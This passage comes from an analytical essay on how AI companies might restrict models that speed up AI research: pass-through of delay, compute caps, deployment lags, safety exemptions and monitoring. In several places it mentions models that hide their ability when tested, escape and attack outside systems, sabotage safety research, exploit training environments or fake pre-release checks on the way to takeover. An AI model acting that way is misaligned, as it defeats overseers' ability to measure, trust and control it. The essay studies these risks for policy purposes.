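When k is 1, the formula simplifies to u × D × (s − c). Safety research then loses nothing from a restriction that slows both kinds of research equally, however long it lasts and however useful the model is, so the fourth premise is false. In general, safety research breaks even when k equals (1 − s)/(1 − c). Under a blanket restriction, that ratio is 1, and the premise is true whenever other developers make up any of the delay. If the restriction spares safety research, the ratio in this example is 0.25, so safety research loses only if other developers make up more than three-quarters of the delay.

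The formula treats all the speeds as constant, but u rises as models improve, and researchers who lose a tool may need time to regain their pace when it returns. A capabilities team can also plan experiments during a restriction and run them all soon after it ends, which would make the true delay shorter than D × (1 − c). Some safety work depends more on calendar time than on speed. Watching how a model behaves over six months of use takes six months with any tool, so a delay helps that work even if s is low.

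The formula also weights every month of safety work equally. Bowkis and colleagues gave reasons to weight unchecked automated research less, which would shrink both the gains and the losses in the table.

### How far one company's delay postpones the danger

Nobody seems to have estimated k, although whether a blanket restriction harms safety research depends on it. People usually assume it's low. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that each week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. So no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them agree that a slowdown would make AI safer.

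But k also depends on which company is ahead. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of the next one. If a restriction delays the leader by 1.2 months, it still reaches the dangerous capability first, and the danger arrives 1.2 months later. If the restriction delays the leader by nine months, the second company gets there first and the danger is postponed by only six months. The average pass-through is then 6/9, or about 0.67, and further delay to the leader does not postpone the danger. A company in second place may have a pass-through near zero from the start. Under the same mistaken restriction, safety research could therefore lose no time at the leading company and 2.4 months at the one behind it.

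Small developers probably can't catch up with a leader that pauses for a few months. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, notes that algorithmic progress is harder to monitor than computing power, so developers who escape a restriction can keep getting more out of the same hardware. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, to match a leader that had stopped. A developer with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. Carlsmith adds that algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, or faster if AI does the research. Either way, a three-month restriction mainly helps the few companies with computing power comparable to the leader's.

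Even a restriction that formally applies to everyone can have gaps. *We're not ready*, an older post on pausing and responsible scaling, warns that a campaign for a pause might produce only a "partial pause". Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others, or governments might ban large training runs but let companies keep improving algorithms and buying hardware. In the second case, developers could make rapid progress as soon as the ban ended, which would undo much of the delay.

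A company can raise k if it persuades others to slow down by holding back itself. Carlsmith argues that AI development needn't be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and only 10% if neither rushes. If the competitor is racing, you have reason to race too. If the competitor holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so you would probably prefer to hold back as well. He compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is stable once each player expects it of the other.

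He doesn't claim that real developers are in this position. A company that doubts the danger will race regardless. But if several leading companies take the danger seriously, one company's public designation might lead the others to slow down, and k could be close to 1. This could happen whether or not the designation was correct, at least until the company withdrew it.

### The probability that justifies a restriction

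Let L be the loss if a company restricts a model and the designation is wrong, and B the net benefit if the designation is right. If the probability of the capability is p, restricting the model brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. The first is larger when:

p > L/(L + B)

To see how much L matters, suppose a model makes safety research 1.5 times as fast, a restriction lasts three months, and other developers make up all the delay, so k is 0. If safety research stops completely, a false positive sets it back by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 months of unaided work. If the company exempts its safety researchers and their work keeps 90% of its speed, the loss is a tenth of that, or 0.45 months. Let B be worth 9 months of safety work in both cases. The company should then restrict the model if the probability exceeds 0.45/9.45, about 5%, with the exemption, or 4.5/13.5, about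 33%, without it.

A company that put the probability at 20% should therefore apply the lighter rule but not the harsher one. Losing safety research can be a good reason not to act on thin evidence, but a company can avoid most of that loss by choosing a lighter restriction, even if it learns nothing new about the model.

The choice of 9 months for B is arbitrary. B includes protection against sabotage, theft and loss of control, which has to be measured by how many months of safety research someone would give up for it. People will disagree enormously about that number, but the bar depends only on the ratio of L to B. If a false positive loses a tenth as much as a correct designation gains, the bar is about 9%, and if the two are equal it is 50%.

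Keeping B the same also favored the harsher restriction, because stopping safety research loses 4.5 months even when the designation is correct, which reduces the net benefit. If a restriction loses C months whether or not the designation is correct, and its gross benefit is G, then L is C, B is G − C, and the rule simplifies to p > C/G. With G at 13.5 for both restrictions, the threshold is still 33% for the harsher one but falls to about 3% for the lighter one.

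A false positive can do harm beyond the lost research. Carlsmith worries that badly calibrated restraint could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. A company that restricts a model, finds no sign of the suspected capability and lifts the restriction may have more trouble persuading its staff to accept another. The practice might also make the second restriction go more smoothly, and it's hard to say which effect would be larger.

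### How compounding raises the benefit of a correct designation

If AI progress accelerates further AI progress, the benefit of a correct designation can be much more than the few months by which a restriction delays research. Under the central estimates of Chan, Winter and colleagues, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and a dangerous model is four doublings away. The model would arrive in 18 months at a steady pace, but in about 12.5 months with shrinking doubling times.

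Suppose a company makes a precautionary designation and spends three months checking whether it was right. If it was wrong, the company lifts the restriction. If it was right, the company stops AI's contribution to capabilities research from growing, so each doubling keeps taking 4.5 months. It also lets its safety researchers use the model freely. With k at 1, this delays the danger by about 5.5 months, and safety researchers working at 1.5 times their unaided speed get roughly 8 more months' worth of work done.

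The benefit of the restriction grows faster than the distance to the dangerous model. If that model is eight doublings away, reaching it would take 36 months at a steady pace and about 17 with compounding. Preventing the acceleration then gains 19 months, equivalent to about 29 months of unaided safety work. That is about three and a half times the benefit at four doublings.

If a company's safety research stops during the three-month check, the simpler rule, p > C/G, justifies the restriction only when the probability p is above about 55% at four doublings, or 16% at eight. If safety research continues at 90% of its normal speed, the thresholds are about 5% and 2%.

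The comparison still depends on pass-through. At k = 0.5, the benefit at four doublings is about 4 months of work, less than the 4.5 months lost by stopping safety research. This benefit alone would then not justify the harsher restriction at any probability, although the protection against sabotage and theft might.

All of this depends on progress compounding. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects compounding to be strong. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports on the second of his three Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety. In the lecture, he argued that AI had produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning research went the same way. He accepted that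 machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and is held back more by shortages of computing power, but thought the money and attention going into automating it might make up for that.

The analogy to mathematics is limited because a mathematician can check a proof without a large computing cluster, while testing a new training method often requires an expensive experiment. But it does show that a research field can change pace within weeks, which would leave a company little time to correct a missed designation.

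AI researchers disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) hosted a conversation between two of them, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. According to his summary, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

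We can use their figures as very rough estimates of the chance that a model past the threshold sets off eight doublings of compounding progress. The expected benefit of restricting such a model is then about 6 months on Erdil's figure (20% of 29 months) and at least 14 months on Kokotajlo's. If safety research stops during the check, Erdil would need to be about 78% sure that the model was past the threshold to favor restricting it, and Kokotajlo no more than 31%. If safety research keeps 90% of its speed, Erdil would need to be about 8% sure and Kokotajlo 3%, so both could approve of the restriction despite disagreeing about the future of AI.

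### Would an overrated model have helped safety research?

A good reply to the worry about false positives is that the harm they do is limited. Safety and capabilities researchers use many of the same skills, including writing code, running experiments and interpreting results, so a model too weak to speed up one kind of research will seldom speed up the other by much.

Suppose the company takes away only the newest model and everyone goes back to the previous one, which has an uplift of v. If both models speed up the two kinds of research equally, s and c are both v/u, and the formula becomes:

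loss of safety work = D × (1 − k) × (u − v)

Over three months at k = 0.5, going from an uplift of 1.6 back to 1.5 loses the equivalent of 0.15 months of unaided work, or four to five days. Going from 1.8 back to 1.5 loses 0.45 months. These losses are small, and a company could reasonably ignore them if it thought there was a serious chance that the model was dangerous.

The reply is weaker for models just below the threshold. If the uplift falls from 3 to 1.5, the loss is 2.25 months. Some thresholds are so high that such a model might not count as dangerous even though it speeds up research a great deal. For example, a model could make every safety researcher three times as fast and still fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold standard for Critical. Near misses are also the hardest to tell from true positives, so the company will probably need longer to discover its mistake, which makes D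 large as well as u − v. The restriction also slows capabilities research, but at k = 0.5 this offsets only half of the loss.

A model could help safety research much more than it helps its developer build stronger models, because the two kinds of research don't need exactly the same skills or resources. OpenAI's agents found holes in its training environments in September because they were good at hacking, which doesn't make a model good at designing its successor. The alignment agents that Chen and colleagues tested could try a method on a single GPU, while capabilities research at the largest scale may have to wait for scarce computing power.

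Suppose a new model raises the uplift of safety research from 1.5 to 3 but doesn't speed up capabilities research. If the company overrates the model and withdraws it for three months, s is 0.5 and c is 1, and the loss is 4.5 months. Pass-through makes no difference because capabilities research hasn't slowed. This mistake seems quite possible, since a test of short, self-contained research tasks might measure only the skills that alignment experiments need and miss what slows down a large training run.

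A model could also be better at capabilities research than at alignment research. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggested that training on tasks with checkable answers may improve the former more than the latter. Restricting such a model would delay the danger without slowing safety research much, even if the model's overall ability fell short of the threshold.

The reply fails completely when researchers are studying the model itself. In the earlier example, the overrated model had an uplift of 1.6 and its predecessor had 1.5. If tests on the new model make up 30% of the company's safety work, those tests stop and the other 70% continues at 1.5/1.6, or about 94%, of its speed, so safety research as a whole keeps about 66% of its speed. Over three months at k = 0.5, the loss is 1.5 months, ten times the loss when researchers used the model only as a tool.

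That is probably too high, because researchers who can't test the new model can do other work until the restriction ends and then test it. But by then the company may be about to replace the model, and evidence about how a model behaves is most useful before anyone builds on it.

### Slowing down now or saving the pause for later

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, comes closest to this way of weighing the two errors. He argues that restraint does some harm even in a perfectly coordinated world, because it delays the benefits of safe AI, including protection from other disasters. He assumes a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, and a 0.75% annual risk of death for the average person. If safe superintelligence would end both risks, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to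 1 percentage points. He thinks this is easy to achieve for at least a few years.

On his figures, delay by itself does very little harm over the periods that matter to a single designation. The three-month restriction in the first example puts capabilities research 1.2 months behind. Even if the whole world waited that long, it would add about 0.01 percentage points to the risk of some other existential catastrophe, which is tiny compared with almost any estimate of the risk from AI.

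Under his test, safety progress is also the whole point of waiting. A restriction that stops safety research for three months does not reduce the risk, except by giving people a chance to improve security or think. Carlsmith therefore calls alignment research on real AI systems, including automated research, "the key goal of capability restraint". He says that a slowdown designed to make room for such research must provide enough computing power and access to sufficiently capable models. He criticises people who would keep a pause at a 1% risk without asking how fast safety is improving, and rejects the idea that the safety community should give up technical work and campaign only for a ban.

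Christiano puts much more weight on acting soon. In the first of his November lectures, he said that developing AI as fast and as easily as possible would make the risk of AI takeover "something like a coin flip". He described the available fixes for models' misbehaviour as promising but partial, and said it might be necessary to slow down or stop. According to the introduction to the published lectures, he thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later when it matters.

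In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, and put the risk of takeover over the same period closer to 10% than 1%. He stressed that these numbers are judgements and aren't based on a model or track record. Anyone who shares them will think that B is enormous, and that a company should restrict a model on very little evidence.

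Even so, according to Patel, Christiano wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models' weights and research secrets. He isn't recommending that safety researchers stop using AI, and he expects people to depend on AI systems to find a solution to alignment as development speeds up. A pause on better algorithms would leave safety teams free to use today's models, so it would lower c much more than s, as in the right-hand column of the table. He and the people who worry about false positives may disagree more about how much danger there is than about restrictions.

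Theft is central to his case. If a company builds a very powerful model and holds it back, a rival government could steal it and continue developing it. In that case, k would fall towards zero, and the company could no longer slow down even if it saw its own models going wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that theft would be disastrous, but in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, published in his newsletter, thezvi, he writes that people worry far too much about rivals simply catching up, even if the top American companies paused for a substantial period. If he is right, k is fairly high as long as the weights stay secure, and weeks spent on security protect the value of every later restriction.

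An older proposal has almost the opposite timing. A cautious developer, or a group of them, advances as fast as its competitors until its models can do a great deal of alignment research. It then stops capabilities work and uses its whole lead for safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". The proposal is attractive because a month of lead allows more safety research when the models are better. With a six-month lead, a team that works at twice its unaided speed can do 12 months' worth of work before its rivals catch up. If it waits until its models make it ten times as fast, it can do 60 months' worth.

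A company following this plan loses more safety research to a false positive than the first formula suggests. A three-month restriction at c = 0.6 uses up 1.2 months of its lead. Those months are worth 2.4 months of unaided work if spent now at double speed, but would have been worth 12 if spent later at ten times unaided speed. This is perhaps the best argument against restricting a model too early, and it applies even if the company exempts its safety researchers from the restriction.

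However, a plan to stop later only works if the company really does stop. By then it will have a very valuable model and strong commercial reasons to keep going. Its automated researchers may also produce more than people can check, so an apparent tenfold uplift could be much smaller in practice. Models will probably become good at alignment research at about the same time as capabilities research, and they might develop the more dangerous ability, capabilities research, first.

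The company would also need to recognise the right moment to pause. If it overestimates its models, it stops while they are still poor alignment researchers and wastes part of its lead. If it underestimates them, it continues past the point where it could safely have stopped. Saving the pause for later therefore still requires the company to measure AI research ability, which is difficult. It also makes a missed designation more dangerous, because the company will be moving faster when it makes the mistake.

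Carlsmith prefers standards that apply again at each new level of capability over reliance on one well-timed pause. He wants developers to have a realistic way to meet the standards and continue, and he would let the standards change if less careful projects were catching up. Under this system, a company that wrongly stopped at one level would lose weeks of its lead but keep the rest for the next level.

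## Restrictions designed to spare safety research

A company that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can still limit the harm from a mistake. It could halt all work with the model, exempt safety research from the halt, or let everyone keep using the model in isolated and monitored environments. It could also leave access unchanged and cap the computing power used for capabilities research, or delay using a model for AI research until it reaches a certain age. Some of these rules can apply to every frontier model regardless of its research ability, so overrating a model wouldn't trigger them.

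### Halting all work with a model

A blanket halt is easy to administer because nobody has to decide what counts as safety research. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), an early proposal from the research organisation GovAI, describes an industry-wide halt. A developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities pauses certain research and development. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work, and all of them resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

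Because rivals stop too, the delay pass-through could be close to 1, in which case safety researchers would get back the time they lose. A company that halts alone can't count on this.

A halt can be hard to end. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours (2026) likes the logic of making companies prove a model safe before they continue, since the slowdown lasts only as long as the problem does. But she warns that these checkpoints are only as reliable as the tests, and that about half the time, OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested. A company that had overrated a model might therefore struggle to prove it safe, because low scores could mean the model was weak or was hiding its ability.

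### Waiting periods with a safety exemption

Anthropic adopted a much narrower rule on 30 November 2026. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter article critical of the company. This is a deployment lag, a rule that limits AI research to models older than a set age.

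Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which would give people time to study a new model before it helped build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction under control.

The 14-day rule slows capabilities teams only a little. If they fall back to a model that gives them two-thirds of their speed, they lose a third of 14 days, or just under five days per model, and safety teams lose no time. A 90-day wait would set capabilities teams back 30 days per model if they had the newest model the rest of the time.

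If capabilities teams have to wait before using each new model, they might never have the newest one. The three unreleased Anthropic models in METR's assessment all finished training between July and October, which suggests a new model roughly every 40 days. At that rate, a 14-day wait would end well before the next model arrived, but a 60-day wait would always keep capabilities teams one or two models behind, and a 90-day wait two or three, while safety teams would always have the newest. A fixed wait also becomes stricter as progress speeds up, since 60 days then covers a larger gain in ability.

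A deployment freeze goes further and lets AI research use only models below a set capability level. METR's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its earlier pace, and would be moving at 1.2 times without AI's added contribution since October 2025, then limiting capabilities research to the models available then would slow it to about 63% (1.2/1.9) of its current speed. That share would shrink as the permitted models fell further behind. If the company set the level too low because it overestimated what its models could do, a safety exemption would protect alignment work from the mistake for as long as the exemption lasted.

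Exempting safety research from a restriction does not reduce the risks of that research. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that researchers often test versions of models that lack the public versions' safeguards. Such versions attacked Hugging Face in July. The article also warns that a capable model could quietly sabotage research by altering some numbers or burying inconvenient results. An exempt safety team would be an obvious target, since the company uses its results to help decide whether to trust the model.

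### Isolated and monitored access

One response is to restrict where people use the model rather than what they use it for. Researchers run it in an environment cut off from the internet and the company's other systems, where software monitors it. The company doesn't have to classify their work, but it still has to decide who moves into the secure environment first. When OpenAI moved its Astra workloads, it started with safety research.

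Monitoring slows safety research as much as other AI research if it takes the same share of computing power from both. Using OpenAI's figure for overhead, each would keep about 83% of its speed. The benefit of monitoring is protection against escape and sabotage, but most of that protection is wasted if the system's research ability was overestimated.

The safeguards also have to be in use. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who worked on the paper on intelligence explosions, as saying that often "internal safeguards have not been deployed." OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every internal use of its frontier models with tools, but an exemption that assumes good monitoring would be dangerous at a company that hasn't.

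### Compute caps and the November exchange

A compute cap limits the share of a developer's computing power that goes to capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can still use any model, but they have less hardware to run it and test its ideas.

The likely effect depends on how much AI research needs computing power. The LessWrong post *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* considers an AI company that has to make do with a tenth of its R&D compute, which covers experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. Its median estimate is that AI progress would be about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If speed follows a power law, so that

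speed ∝ computing power^a

then 10^a = 6, which makes a about 0.78. Halving the computing power would leave 2^(−0.78), or about 58%, of the original speed. The ends of the interval give 53% and 69%. Halving the compute for capabilities research would therefore slow it somewhat more than losing the newest model does in the earlier example.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simpler model, in which progress depends on the growth of computing power. If that growth halves, so does the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. But the model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, the case that most worries people about automated research, so it probably makes caps look more reliable than they are.

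In November 2026 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued for blocking internal deployment of new models rather than reallocating computing power. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, compared the two approaches in a post and judged compute caps about as good or slightly better, though he would ideally combine the two.

A cap on capabilities compute doesn't affect which models safety researchers may use, and it might speed up their work because the company has spare hardware to give them. A block on internal deployment takes the newest model away from everyone in the company, so safety researchers can keep using it only if the block makes an exception for them, as Anthropic's 14-day rule does.

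There are good arguments both for a block and for a cap as the better way to slow capabilities research. A block stops the new model from helping to build its successor, which breaks the loop directly. Under a cap, a much better model could find ways to get more from the remaining hardware. Rodriguez compares this to limiting a car's fuel and finding that engineers have built a more efficient engine. But a block leaves the company free to spend all its hardware on experiments designed by people and older models, which a cap would also slow. If the effects multiply, a block that leaves capabilities research at 67% of its speed and a cap that leaves it at 58% would together leave it at 39%, which supports Lifland's preference for using both.

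Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, favour a version of reallocation. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues propose thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that exceeded one would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They want any policy to impose little burden or be clearly beneficial even if the danger turns out to be unlikely. Moving computing power to safety research meets that standard unusually well, because a false positive would lead to extra safety work.

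A cap can also unintentionally restrict safety research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay by felipecalerof, proposes a hard cap on a developer's total R&D compute, a progressive tax below it, and a limit on individual training runs as a backstop. If the total includes alignment experiments, any compute the safety team uses reduces what is left for the capabilities team, which gives the company a new reason to cut the safety budget. A cap that counts only capabilities research avoids this, but someone has to decide which computing jobs are capabilities research.

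The table compares these designs using the figures above. It assumes that safety researchers lose 5% of their time showing that their work qualifies for an exemption. The last column gives the delay pass-through at which safety research neither gains nor loses, so a lower number is better.

| Design | Safety research keeps | Capabilities research keeps | Break-even pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
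| No one may use the newest model | 67% | 67% | 1 |
| Everyone may use it under monitoring | 83% | 83% | 1 |
| Only safety research may use it | 95% | 67% | 0.15 |
| Only safety research may use it, under monitoring | 79% | 67% | 0.63 |
| Cap that halves capabilities compute | 95% | 58% | 0.12 |
| Cap, and only safety research may use the newest model | 95% | 39% | 0.08 |

Monitoring the exempt work raises the break-even point from 0.15 to 0.63. A company can avoid most of this increase by paying for the monitoring from a central budget instead of the safety team's.

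### Making companies use only what they have released

Jacob Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public*, posted on 24 November 2026, argues that AI companies should be allowed to use only publicly released models for internal R&D. This would close the gap between companies' best internal and public models, which Brinton calculates from METR's data on Anthropic to have averaged about 5 points on Anthropic's capability index from late February to late September. Brinton thinks the rule would make progress more visible and ease the race between companies without badly hurting their revenue, but wouldn't slow progress enough by itself.

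A week later, Dwarkesh Patel proposed an amendment to Amodei's waiting period in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). It would bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public had been using the model for at least 90 days. The public version could have extra safeguards, and could even refuse to do advanced AI research so that foreign rivals couldn't use it for such research. Under this rule, Anthropic could have used its Mythos model for internal AI research only once its safeguarded counterpart, Fable, had been available to the public.

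These proposals would affect safety research differently. Patel's rule mainly concerns building a successor, so an alignment team could presumably study an unreleased model. Brinton's covers "internal R&D", which on its face includes alignment research. Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February and kept it from the public for at least four months. Under a rule with no exemption, its safety researchers would have had to use an older model during that time. If that had slowed them to two-thirds of their usual speed, they would have lost about 40 days of work. They also couldn't have studied Mythos.

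One objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release, because a determined user could trick them into helping with a bioweapon. Patel replies that a company that can't trust its safeguards with the public has even less reason to trust the model to build the next generation, because monitors that can't catch a model helping with a weapon won't catch a group of agents corrupting the training of their successors.

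The reply works better for monitoring than for misuse. An AI company's employees aren't usually trying to build bioweapons, so a model that a stranger could trick might still behave well when an alignment researcher uses it. If such a model could never be released, a rule like Brinton's would permanently keep it from safety researchers unless the rule exempted them. Patel's version has less of this problem, since a company can release the model with safeguards and use the original internally.

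Releasing models earlier may also help competitors. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. A rule that pushed American companies to release sooner would probably shorten the wait before Chinese companies could learn from their models. The article predicts that release delays would preserve the American lead and perhaps widen it, while limits on compute or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

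### Pachocki's common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers agree on limits that none would cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that the limits could depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has improved over time and has asked other developers to do the same, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

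Perplexity is the inverse of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, averaged geometrically over a text. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictions lower the score. A company can measure perplexity precisely without deciding whether the model can replace its researchers, which leaves much less room for over-designation. But developers would have to agree on the test text and how to divide it into tokens. Perplexity would also leave out much of what a model learns after its initial training, including how to work through a problem or carry out a long project, and research ability may depend heavily on those skills.

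This design lets safety researchers keep using every existing model, though they, like everyone else, go without the next one. It also gives companies a reason to support safety research, because the limit lifts only when that research reaches a set milestone. If the milestone would take 12 months to reach without AI help and models double the speed of safety research, the companies wait six months. If they restrict safety teams' use of models so that the research runs at only 60% of that doubled speed, they wait ten months.

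The incentive depends on who decides whether the milestone has been met. Companies that judge it themselves would be tempted to settle for weak evidence. A milestone that nobody could meet would turn the limit into a permanent ban. But with common limits, a mistake would harm any one company less, because its rivals would have stopped at the same point. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the proposal.

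### Safety research that also improves capabilities

Exemptions and caps both depend on separating safety research from capabilities research, but the two overlap heavily. When OpenAI trained its long-running model to remember instructions, the model stayed aligned for longer, but that training presumably also made it better at its tasks. A method that reduces hallucination also makes a product more reliable. The agents in Anthropic's April experiment looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's judgements, and a good method would also help train any model on tasks that people can't grade.

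Some of the overlap between safety and capabilities research is innocent, but an exemption for safety research also gives people a reason to relabel their work. A team that wants the newest model could describe a project on reasoning as a project on honest reasoning. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as capabilities and which as safety, and compares Anthropic's rule to the written instructions that coding agents sometimes ignore.

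The damage depends on whether the work designated as safety research is in fact safety research. Under the exemption in the table, capabilities research keeps 67% of its speed. If half of it continued with the newest model under a safety label, it would keep about 83%. Safety research would still do better than under a blanket halt, since the break-even pass-through would rise from 0.15 to 0.3. The exemption would lose this advantage only if relabelling reached 85% of capabilities research.

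Relabelling capabilities research as safety research does little harm after a false positive, because there was no dangerous acceleration to prevent, but after a correct designation it defeats much of the restriction's purpose. Under a three-month restriction on a model that triples the speed of safety research, with a pass-through of 1, safety research gains about 2.6 months of unaided work if the company labels its research honestly, but only about 1 month if half of capabilities research is relabelled. Relabelling is thus a reason to police an exemption more closely as a company becomes surer that its model is dangerous, but a poor reason to refuse an exemption when the evidence is weak.

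### Outside review and compute accounting

A company could let outsiders check whether its projects are correctly labeled as safety research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes independent auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. They could read project plans, look at the results and ask why a reasoning project counts as safety work.

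In practice, evaluators get less access than proposed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but says neither has given them full employee-like access, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. This would make labels especially hard to check, since companies most want to hide the research that improves capabilities. Mowshowitz also doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that an unwilling company couldn't game.

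Reviewers also need enough staff and authority. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework that would require CAISI, a US government testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule would guarantee an evaluation before release only if the agency could keep up. Reviewing research projects would take far more work than reviewing releases, because a large developer might have thousands of projects. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks just to estimate one company's overall pace.

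Another check is to record which project uses each hour of computing power. Companies already need a record like this to manage their hardware, and an auditor could look for a sudden rise in "safety" computing after a designation. If alignment teams used 5% of a company's compute in June and 30% in July, without hiring anyone, some of the increase would probably be relabelled work, although a company that had simply given its safety teams more compute would show the same rise.

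The records aren't enough to determine what a job is for. One large training run can both test an alignment method and produce a more capable model, and any split of its computing power between the two purposes would be arbitrary. A cap written as a share also needs to state what it is a share of. In 2023 OpenAI promised its new alignment team 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date", over four years. Many people took this to mean 20% of all its computing power, which would have been a much larger amount as the company grew.

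A third option is to exempt only work that rarely improves capabilities, such as dangerous-capability tests, monitoring, interpretability and security, and to require approval for new training methods. Reviewers would have fewer projects to examine, but the best evidence that models speed up alignment research comes from agents that invented training methods, so this rule would put the most paperwork on the research that automation helps most. A company could instead let those projects start immediately and review them only before using the results in its next model. The review could still catch capabilities work labelled as safety research before it affected that model.

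### Researchers outside the company

An internal exemption doesn't help safety researchers at universities, nonprofits and government institutes, who can usually study a model only after its release. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying release without also slowing development and internal use may make AI more dangerous. During such a delay, the company continues its own AI research with a model that outsiders can't examine, and the gap between internal and public models grows.

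The argument rests on a scenario in which a company uses an internal model to build a stronger one, and repeats this until a model is capable of taking over. The takeover may occur only after that model's release, but the models that did the AI research will have already shaped its goals. A safety check just before release would come too late, because a misaligned model might be able to fake the results, or pressure to release the model might keep the company from holding it back.

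METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that safety tests before release are not enough for AI. Such tests suit cars and toys, whose main danger is to customers.

While a release is delayed, outside safety researchers lack both a better research tool and a new model to study. The delay also hides how fast AI is improving. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump. That argument is hard to maintain when the unreleased models are included.

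Patel expects the gap between companies' internal models and their released ones to widen. Preparing a release takes a lot of work that doesn't help a company's own research, such as building safeguards and interfaces, and the commercial reward for releasing a model matters less than the prospect of reaching superintelligence first. When progress is faster, a delay of the same number of months also produces a larger gap in ability.

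The AI Futures post concedes that public release has dangers. It says the risk of catastrophic misuse was low for models like Mythos but could become serious later, and describes faster AI research at other companies as plausibly the biggest downside. A developer can reduce the second risk by making the public version refuse advanced AI research, as Anthropic has tried to do. But that safeguard hinders outside scientists who want to measure the model's research ability, as Kirgis and colleagues found with Fable 5.

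Giving vetted researchers access to a less restricted version would solve much of this. They could work under the same monitoring as the company's own staff, and the company wouldn't have to hand its best research tool to rivals. According to the AI Futures post, selected outsiders could provide some of the benefits of public release, but this would miss most of them, including wider public awareness of what AI can do. Selected access looks much better for the narrower purpose of keeping safety research going, provided the company doesn't choose only friendly researchers.

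If a company designates a model for its AI research ability and responds only by withholding it from the public, its capabilities research continues at full speed while outside safety research stops. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models to get better at detecting misuse. According to The Straits Times, it also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, so the gap between internal and public access shouldn't widen by the whole length of the pause.

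### Correcting a mistake quickly

The loss from a false positive is proportional to how long the restriction lasts, so a company can reduce it by finding its mistake sooner. A simple way to limit the loss is to give every precautionary restriction an expiry date, so that it ends unless someone presents evidence for renewing it. Safety researchers then don't have to prove that the model is harmless to have the restriction lifted.

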